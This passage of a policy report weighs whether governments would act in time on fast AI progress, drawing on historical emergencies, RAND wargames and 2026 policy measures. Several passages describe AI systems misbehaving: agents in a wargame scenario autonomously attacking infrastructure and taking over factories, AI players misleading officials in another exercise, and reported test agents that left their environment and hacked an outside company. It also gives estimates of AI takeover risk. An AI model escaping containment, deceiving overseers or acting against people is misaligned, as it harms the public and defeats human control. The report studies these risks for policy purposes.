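| Atomic bomb | Einstein's letter, August 2, 1939 | Roosevelt approves a faster effort, October 9, 1941 | Full-scale program, December 6, 1941 | 26 | 28 |
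| Covid-19 in the United States | China alerts the US disease control agency, January 3, 2020 | Public health emergency and travel limits, January 31 | National emergency, March 13, and first statewide stay-at-home order, March 19 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Leaded gasoline | Five workers die after making the additive, October 1924 | Surgeon General's conference, May 1925 | Larger filling stations must sell unleaded, July 1974 | 7 | 597 |

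In a letter largely drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt heard about it only in October 1939, when the economist Alexander Sachs got an appointment. A new government committee met ten days later and approved $6,000 for materials, too little to count as serious action. The small sum was partly excusable, because Einstein's letter also said that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and would then have to arrive by ship.

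By July 1941 a committee of British scientists known as MAUD had concluded that about eleven kilograms of the right kind of uranium would be enough for a bomb, an amount an aircraft could easily carry. It had also estimated what a bomb would cost and when it could be ready. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, locked the British findings in his safe and didn't show them to his colleagues. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain in August to find out why nobody was responding. Roosevelt approved a faster effort in October, and the full-scale program began on December 6, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

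The idea of an atomic bomb took 26 months to reach the President in a form he could act on, and launching the program took only two more. Building and testing a bomb took another 43 months. A specific estimate of the bomb's size, its cost and when it could be ready persuaded officials after Einstein's warning had failed to.

With Covid-19, the government understood the threat sooner but couldn't tell how far the virus had spread. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in early February 2020, and regulators didn't let other laboratories use their own tests widely until the end of the month. The national emergency and the first stay-at-home orders came in mid-March, and Congress passed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion on March 27, twelve weeks after the first warning.

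Twelve weeks is very fast for a law of that size, but it was slow compared with the spread of the virus. Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated that imposing the same restrictions one week earlier would have prevented more than 30,000 deaths by early May. A delay that is short for a government can still be much too long if the danger is growing exponentially, as AI capability might.

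The U.S. government's response to leaded gasoline was slow and is unusually well documented. After the 1924 deaths at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, several cities and states banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales the following May, and the Surgeon General called a conference. A committee of experts had only about seven months to investigate. It found no good grounds for a ban, warned that wider use might create new dangers, and asked for more research. Industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades.

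The Surgeon General couldn't have banned leaded gasoline. Congress didn't give a federal agency clear power to do so until 1970. The first rule, on unleaded gasoline, served mainly to protect the catalytic converters in new cars. The full ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles came in 1996.

### Does AI share what made the fast cases fast?

By March 2020, television viewers had seen overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy. The atomic bomb had hurt nobody by 1941, but officials feared that Germany, which was at war, had physicists who might build one. Lead poisoned the public too slowly for most people to notice.

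A company that doubles the speed of its AI research doesn't hurt anyone at first, so AI resembles leaded gasoline, at least until something goes badly wrong. AI also resembles the atomic bomb, because American officials fear that China will develop advanced AI first. But fear of Germany led the US government to build the bomb as fast as it could, and fear of China could easily have the same effect on AI.

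Officials in both fast cases also had the legal powers they needed. Roosevelt could start a secret program with money he already controlled, and in 2020 the administration used decades-old emergency laws. In June 2026 the government also used an existing law to act quickly on AI, but its order only restricted who could use two Anthropic models. An order to slow research inside a company might need a different law, and the company would have more reason to fight it in court.

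Having a plan also helped. Pandemic planners had long discussed closing schools and limiting gatherings, and the MAUD report was close to a plan for building a bomb. AI has no estimate as firm as MAUD's figure of eleven kilograms of uranium-235 for a bomb. The five years of software progress assumed earlier are only a guess, and a president who waits for a firmer number may act too late.

### The limits of Aschenbrenner's precedents

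Aschenbrenner's two main precedents, the bomb and Covid-19, are better evidence that Washington would spend heavily on AI than that it would restrain it.

Governments took far longer to agree on limits to nuclear weapons than the Manhattan Project took to build them. Congress put atomic energy under civilian control in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, but the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons didn't take effect until March 1970, more than 24 years after it. By then five countries had the bomb. If AI follows the same course, the government might join the race within two or three years and agree to limits decades later.

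The government also didn't have to take the atomic bomb away from anyone, since scientists came to Roosevelt asking for money and no company was already selling the technology to millions of customers. Covid-19 is a better precedent for restricting AI, because governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home. But almost everyone wanted the virus to disappear, whereas AI companies have products that people like, investors who expect a return and staff who advise the government.

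Even during a world war, the atomic bomb program took more than two years to get going. If officials took as long to respond to AI after the first frightening demonstrations, they could easily act too late in a fast takeoff.

### Famous emergencies are a biased sample

People remember the atomic bomb and Covid-19 partly because governments eventually took dramatic action on them. Lists of past emergencies rarely include dangers that officials ignored and that turned out to be harmless or did their damage slowly. Even leaded gasoline is included because someone eventually dealt with it and historians wrote about it. No one has studied a case in which a government permanently lost power because it acted too late on a new technology, so the sample leaves out the outcome that matters most for this report.

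The choice of starting date can also make a government look fast. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, give the 2008 financial crisis, Covid-19 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as examples of sudden shifts in what was politically possible. In 2008, Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. But the delay was almost fourteen months if counted from August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because of American mortgage losses. The House of Representatives first rejected the rescue, then approved it four days later, after share prices had plunged.

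The United States and its allies froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves within four days of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They could move that quickly partly because American intelligence had warned of an attack months earlier and officials had used the time to prepare sanctions.

### Putting officials in an AI crisis

RAND runs the largest series of exercises on how officials might respond to advanced AI. By October 2025 it had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, according to RAND's Girven. *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

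A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Between ten and sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the group on a crisis, and the players discuss options that their imaginary staff have drawn up and recommend a response. In a second turn, the crisis gets worse or changes direction, and they decide again. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

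Smith and colleagues explain that the designers of RAND's exercises think American policy on AGI is more likely to develop through crises than to be made in advance, so they want to find out what officials would need when a crisis arrives. The exercises therefore start from something close to the assumption that government acts too late.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack hits robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own and are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

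The players' first problem was that each suspect required a different response. If China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and they wanted to mobilize to prevent a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The players didn't think the government could prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

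Once players knew the attacker was an AI, those in all four runs wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data center to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan for continuing to develop AI during the attack, because they thought they would need AI for defense.

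The participants were less representative of a real cabinet than the exercise's format implied. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of officials. Still, some participants had held very senior posts, and most of the problems they raised were practical ones that a real committee would also face.

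### Would they slow down or speed up?

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario is a better test of whether officials would restrain AI. In it, intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

In the six runs of the exercise that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, players often recommended investing more capital, relaxing energy rules and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold China back, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an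 understanding with China.

As in the earlier comparison of a pause with a race, players who saw the same evidence reached opposite conclusions because they judged the two risks differently. They also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

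*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help with the next outbreak but would not reveal the danger of a new AI model until someone had misused it.

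### The tools they wished they had

RAND's European branch used the same two-turn format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing the cabinet in each exercise. The crisis began when criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

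The officials had no agreed threshold for when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They couldn't check the model's risks for themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. In the second turn, an openly available model with similar abilities appeared, so pressure on one company no longer helped. The officials needed other countries to cooperate, but negotiations were too slow.

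An independent way to judge AI models was one of the clearest needs in these exercises. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to analyze the AI behind the attack, players in Two Moonshots wanted to check the company's claim, and the European officials wanted to know how dangerous FlowGPT was. Most of the expertise is in private companies, so some of the American players suggested quickly partnering with AI labs. This would be faster than building a government team, but officials could end up depending on the companies they were investigating, as the government depended on companies in the case of leaded gasoline.

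Players also wanted secure communications, backup systems for essential services, a way to shut down particular machines, and a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI. A committee can order all of these on the first day of a crisis, but it would probably wait months or years for most of them. The players could decide within two hours but had much less ability to carry out their decisions.

The US Army reached a similar conclusion after an exercise with technology companies in 2026. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads its cyber command, wrote down 19 lessons and told Breaking Defense and other reporters that "none of them are a product." The biggest was that commanders had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) also quotes him as saying that what the Army had expected in 12 to 18 months "has arrived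 today." RAND's scenarios are also set 12 to 18 months ahead, so a plan based on one could be out of date almost as soon as officials finish it.

In *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, members of two House committees defended American transportation during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations chose the attacks. The members spread their defenses widely, while the agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and later turned to the logistics software the members had left exposed. The exercise shows how an opponent can exploit a government that protects itself against the previous attack. It doesn't show that AI is a better strategist than Congress, because the agent could see the members' choices before it moved.

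### Games that cover years

Intelligence Rising is a game in which teams play the United States, China and large technology companies. It gives some evidence of whether a government would let a problem build up for years, which a two-hour crisis can't show. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In most games, AI companies advanced faster than governments could plan for. The score for global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

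But the rules make this result likely. Each turn represents two years, and each team gets only two policy actions per turn. The designers also assumed that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They ran the games themselves and identified the patterns afterward, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

How the players used their two actions is more informative. Some government teams were still working on misinformation, data rules or autonomous weapons when companies were close to developing the most advanced AI in the game. American teams spent much of their time on elections. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes shifted their attention to other goals in later turns. Those that left negotiations until the end usually failed to reach a satisfactory deal. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly,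 at least one team usually broke the agreement.

Most of these players weren't officials. They included students, academics and people from think tanks and AI companies, and at least 39 of the games had an AI expert. These teams probably understood AI better than a typical cabinet does, which makes the governments' slowness more striking. But real ministers have thousands of staff and can work on more than one problem at a time.

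The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, which helped shape *AI 2027*, also follows events over a longer period. Players take the roles of officials, company leaders and AI systems, so the AI can mislead a government that relies on it. Kokotajlo often sees rapid upheavals and treaties in the exercise, which suggests that informed players can find a way to slow down. But the same people wrote the scenarios and designed the exercise, so it isn't an independent check on their forecasts.

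Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop on March 26, 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About thirty security officials, researchers and people from the AI industry discussed five futures for 2030, ranging from a halt in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. They didn't have to manage a crisis, so the workshop shows what they expected rather than how fast they could act.

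In one of those futures, private companies in three countries control superintelligence, and their governments have either chosen not to take charge or tried and failed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments bring AI companies under democratic state control before this happens. But some participants thought governments would try to nationalize the technology once its strategic importance became fully apparent, which in this scenario would be too late. Participants discussing a scenario without further AI breakthroughs worried that security services might miss important changes because of institutional inertia. Another group, discussing whether superintelligence would solve the world's problems, pointed out that many problems persist "not for lack of information or good ideas" but for lack of political will.

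### What a game leaves out

Most of these exercises leave out the time it takes to detect a threat. In Robot Insurgency, for example, players learn within a week that AI agents were behind the attack. In the real SolarWinds breach, hackers got into US government networks through a software update and went undetected for about nine months. A private security company found them in December 2020, and the US government took another four months to formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service. AI that only speeds up research inside a company would leave even less evidence.

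Participants in an exercise are also less likely than a real cabinet to doubt the crisis. Someone who accepts an invitation to an exercise about AGI expects AGI to matter, and an expert explains the crisis at the start. A real cabinet would hear from skeptics and company lobbyists, and it might have a war or a budget to deal with on the same day. Real ministers would have some advantages, since they could call on intelligence agencies and would have longer than two hours. But the exercise probably still makes governments look faster than they are, because everyone in it takes the crisis seriously from the first minute.

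To better test whether participants notice the important sign, organisers could hide it among several weeks of ordinary reports and see who, if anyone, passes it on. To test whether decisions can be carried out, organisers would need working inspectors, lawyers and engineers, since a committee can order a shutdown without finding out whether anyone knows how to do it.

An exercise helps only if somebody acts on the results. From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of medical supplies. Less than three months later, the first warning about Covid-19 arrived, and the government ran into both problems again.

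## How much have governments understood and done by late 2026?

By December 2026, the US government was paying attention to advanced AI. It had arranged early access to some new models, pushed one company to switch off two of them for part of June, and put its intelligence chief in charge of a task force. But no federal rule slowed AI research inside an American company, and an official who thought of AI only as a very good hacking tool would have taken most of the same steps. In China, the Communist Party's theory journal described the danger of an intelligence explosion more directly than any American policy did, but the government had not yet passed a law to address it.

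The table sorts the main 2026 measures and the European and British arrangements by what officials seem to understand, what they can learn and what they can stop.

| Measure | Binding on companies? | Shows awareness of superintelligence or an intelligence explosion? | Gives the state information? | Lets the state stop or slow anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on AI and security, June 2 | No | No, it concerns hacking | Yes, up to 30 days' early access to some models | No |
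| US export control order to Anthropic, June | Yes | No | Little | Yes, use of two models |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | Yes | Hardly | No | Only Anthropic's military business |
| US order renaming AI, September 29 | No, only on federal agencies | In name only | No | No |
| White House accord, September 29, with deadlines agreed on December 3 | No | Unclear | Not directly | No |
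| US security agency's request to pause cryptography research, reported in December | No | No | Yes, the companies had already shared their findings | Not so far |
| China's plans for AI legislation, November 3 | Not yet | Unclear in the plans, clear in a party journal | Not yet | Not yet |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly | Yes, mostly once a model is on the market | Yes, sales in Europe |
| British model testing | No | Yes, in official scenarios | Yes, if companies cooperate | No |

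### Thirty days with a new model

Until mid-2026, the Trump administration mostly removed obstacles to AI. In its July 2025 action plan, it promised to cut "red tape". In December 2025, Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal funding (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

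The first measure toward more government oversight of advanced AI almost didn't happen. In late May the White House seemed ready to sign an executive order and had invited top AI executives to attend, but it abruptly postponed the event, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump said on May 21 that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Twelve days later he signed a milder version, which gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. The draft would have allowed up to 90, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

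*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary for the companies, and one clause rules out using the order to create a licensing or approval system.

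*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Scientific American) describes the order as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. That description is fair, because the NSA, which has some of the best hackers in government, can now test models before most customers see them.

But the framework covers only hacking. A model that could do most of a laboratory's research but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify. The 30 days also come before a planned release, so they don't apply to a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. Developers may ask the government to assess models still under development, which could give officials an early look at internal models, but they don't have to ask.

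The framework is confidential. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't easily tell whether the government is learning anything important. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Governments often build oversight this way, but the clause against licensing means that doing so here would require a later order or law.

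### A new name and a one-page accord

On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the legal meaning stayed the same. The new term covers everything that existing law defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set. It therefore includes spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only consultation behind the change was an online poll of Trump's followers.

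Because of the new name, an official who wants to warn a minister that superintelligence is close now has to explain that the word means something other than the software the department already uses. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve the term for models close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence". The order did give Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress. A precise definition could be useful, because lawmakers could attach duties to it.

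On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord commits them to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely, but the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

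Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) pointed out that he didn't explain what powers it would have. On October 15 the group adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers. The study covers cybersecurity, biological weapons, and "model control and accountability". The last of these is the closest any of these American measures comes to addressing whether people can keep control of advanced AI.

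The 120 days end in mid-February 2027. If other developers are moving as fast as Anthropic, AI will improve in that time about as much as it used to in eight months.

On December 3 the six companies agreed that by December 31 each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31 each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

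These commitments will change little at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have had safety teams for years and have already let METR examine internal models. They may change more at Nvidia or SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The auditors could learn a lot if companies let them see unreleased models. But none of the five commitments requires a company to show the government what its auditor finds, so officials may know no more in February than they do now.

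### Where Washington has used pressure

The administration has been much tougher with Anthropic than these documents suggest, but it has mostly not tried to slow the company's research or make it safer. The June export control order limited who could use two Anthropic models, and the Pentagon's dispute with the company was about giving the military more freedom to use AI.

That dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's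 designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The worry is sensible and applies to every AI supplier. It resembles the fear that a chief executive could build hidden loyalties into a model the army depends on. But the Pentagon raised it against a company that wanted to limit military use of its models, and switching to a supplier that sets fewer limits does not reduce the risk.

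The NSA came closer to restraining research. In early December, the *New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on December 5, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

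Officials learned about a dangerous result early because the companies chose to tell them. The officials then tried to stop a line of research, which no other American measure does. This supports Herd's view that people in the security establishment will notice what matters. The companies' response suggests that noticing is not enough, although they did part of what the agency wanted, and the agency may have tougher options it hasn't used.

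However, the request is weak evidence that the NSA understands an intelligence explosion. The agency has tried to influence civilian cryptography research since the 1970s, and it would probably have made the same request if human mathematicians had found the weaknesses.

### China, Europe and Britain

The plainest official warning appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet.

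An essay in a party journal can prepare officials for a new policy, but it doesn't set policy. On November 3, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If "whole life cycle" includes the months before release, these standards could cover the internal models that most Western rules miss. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also miss these models, because they require security assessments for some public services but exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public.

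The Chinese government may need new laws less than the American government does. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market debut of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. The government could probably stop a training run quickly too if its leaders wanted to, but it is harder to tell whether they want to. In September 2026, China joined every other member of the G20 group of large economies in endorsing a nonbinding, American-backed framework for light regulation, which encourages governments not to set up new agencies to regulate AI. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 issued that month, opens with productivity, industry and economic growth.

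Europe has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The EU's code of practice lists loss of control among the risks companies must assess. But the Commission has little information about models before they reach the market, and withdrawing a model from sale in Europe wouldn't stop an American company from using it for research in California.

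The British government understands the risks of AI well but has little power over the companies building it. Its official scenarios treat misaligned superintelligence as a serious possibility, and its AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced model testers in any government. But the institute can test a company's models only if the company agrees, and it can't block a release.

Governments have not combined these strengths. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance system at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. The US had already rejected the idea in February.

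### Did a warning shot move policy?

In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. This was close to a textbook example of a warning shot, and OpenAI was already one of the companies that officials watched most closely.

Basu describes the September accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. If so, the response took a few months and was voluntary. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day OpenAI's president signed the accord, the *New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The White House relied on self-policing despite this good evidence against it.

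The break-in may still have had some effect, since the accord's call for outside evaluators and the task force's interest in "model control" both fit the problem it exposed. But several AI leaders were publicly asking for slower development in September, so it is hard to separate the effect of the break-in from that of their warnings.

The government issued a compulsory order in June over Amazon's claim about Anthropic's safeguards, which involved no known victim, but an actual break-in by AI agents led only to a page of promises. The difference is probably partly legal. Officials could stretch an export law to cover foreigners using a product, but no existing law fits as well when a company loses control of agents it never sold. The administration was also already fighting with Anthropic. The strength of the response depended more on the available legal powers and existing disputes than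 on how serious the danger was.

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, hospital deaths move Congress to act. Congress's response to the OpenAI incident makes it look less likely that a small disaster would have this effect, but doesn't prove the idea unrealistic, because nobody is known to have died in that incident.

### Aschenbrenner's dates so far

Aschenbrenner made his forecast in June 2024, and its first political dates have now arrived.

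| Forecast | Expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shocking jumps in AI capability | 2025 or 2026 | Happened |
| Agents start to automate software engineering widely | 2027 or 2028 | Early, at least inside the leading AI companies |
| The mood in Washington turns somber | Around 2026 or 2027 | Partly |
| A national AI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet |
| Intelligence explosion | 2028 or 2029 | Too early to tell, but research has sped up |

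Attitudes have changed most in Congress and on the campaign trail. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The President is less somber. On December 4 he said that the technology "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". This is more cautious than his position in May, when he was concerned about getting in the way of America's lead, but it falls far short of the fear Aschenbrenner expected.

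Aschenbrenner was right about which parts of government would be involved. The head of the intelligence agencies runs the task force, the NSA decides which models count as dangerous, and the Pentagon has had the most bitter dispute with a lab. Aschenbrenner also expected companies to cooperate more or less voluntarily, and in September they did.

Talk of a Manhattan Project for AI started earlier than he predicted. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one aimed at AGI. A year later Trump compared the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, to the original Manhattan Project. But neither Genesis nor the accord merges the leading labs or puts the government in charge of them. His forecast of a national project could still come true, since the period he gave runs to the end of 2028.

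Automated coding arrived earlier than he expected, while the US government is at best on his schedule. The combination is more worrying than any single date because the short gap he forecast between the start of the project and the intelligence explosion could disappear.

### Has the state woken up or only learned the words?

People close to the September accord disagreed about whether it was enough. Anthropic's Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as sufficient and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

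There is a decent case that the federal government now takes the risks of AI seriously. In December 2025 the administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI, and within a year it was testing models before release and pressing companies to hire auditors. That was a fast change for an administration that took office promising to leave the industry alone. Officials have also shown they will coerce a leading AI company when they think national security requires it. At least one agency learned about dangerous research results before the public did and tried to limit the work.

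Washington has arguably adopted little more than the vocabulary of superintelligence. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for everything from chatbots to spam filters, its main safety agreement has no penalties, and its task force has no announced powers. In September, RAND set out several possible American strategies for superintelligence and recommended keeping options open by funding ways to monitor frontier AI, technology for verifying agreements, expert regulators and emergency plans. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a broader criticism of Washington in *Import AI 473* (2026). He thinks the country is mostly following a different strategy on RAND's list, "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. He compares this to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on the brakes.

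Clark's description still fits fairly well, though he wrote it before the accord and his company has an interest in what Washington does. The government has started on the monitoring that RAND recommended, through the NSA's tests, but has announced little on RAND's other recommendations. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government's expertise is shrinking.

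The best evidence of how much officials understand is that they have not asked AI companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. METR's assessment and Anthropic's amended filing had made this acceleration public by November 10. Three weeks later, the White House and six AI companies agreed on five safety commitments, none of which requires such reporting.

The government recognizes AI as a weapon, a target for spies and a source of national power, but it shows little sign of understanding the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, which could leave officials short of time. The officials in *AI 2027* are at a similar stage in February 2027, six months before they understand this loop. The task force's study of "model control" could help real officials understand it sooner, if the study covers the models that companies keep for internal use and how fast those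 models are improving the next ones.

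## How likely is it that government acts too late?

Late action is probably somewhat more likely than not. If the first usable warning sign came in November 2026 and AI takes over AI research as soon as some leading forecasters now expect, a simple model gives a roughly 55% to 70% chance that the US government will take longer to respond than its warning window allows. The closest published forecasts give odds on how hard governments and companies will try to slow AI down, but not on whether anyone will succeed before AI reaches decisive capability.

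### Odds on how hard anyone will try

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible futures into five plans by how much political will each needs. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives about ten years for safety work while AI improves slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C needs only a leading company that is willing to spend its lead of two to nine months on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power and little support. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

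Only Plans A and B need a government to restrain anyone, but Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. This advice is about where effort is most useful, but it suggests that Greenblatt doesn't expect governments to act in time.

Greenblatt and five others also wrote *AI 2040*, which uses similar letters for slightly different plans. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects the odds that five of the six gave. The last column below is this report's addition and applies the definition of response delay used above.

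| Plan | What happens | Odds across five authors | Does government restrain AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together and verify it | 3–15% | Yes |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | Yes |
| C+ | American regulation slows AI by at least two months | 8–25% | Yes, if two months is enough |
| C | The leading company slows itself by at least a month | 10–20% | No |
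| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | No |

The rest of the probability goes to other outcomes, including an indefinite halt. All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, gives it 50%. Nobody gives Plan C less than 10%, so Larsen has at most 40% left for all futures in which a government restrains AI. The same calculation gives a maximum of 60% each for Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean, 62% for Greenblatt and 65% for Lifland. The real figures are probably lower, because the remainder presumably includes races with even less safety work than Plan D. The lowest odds for Plans A, B and C+ add up to 19%, which sets a lower bound.

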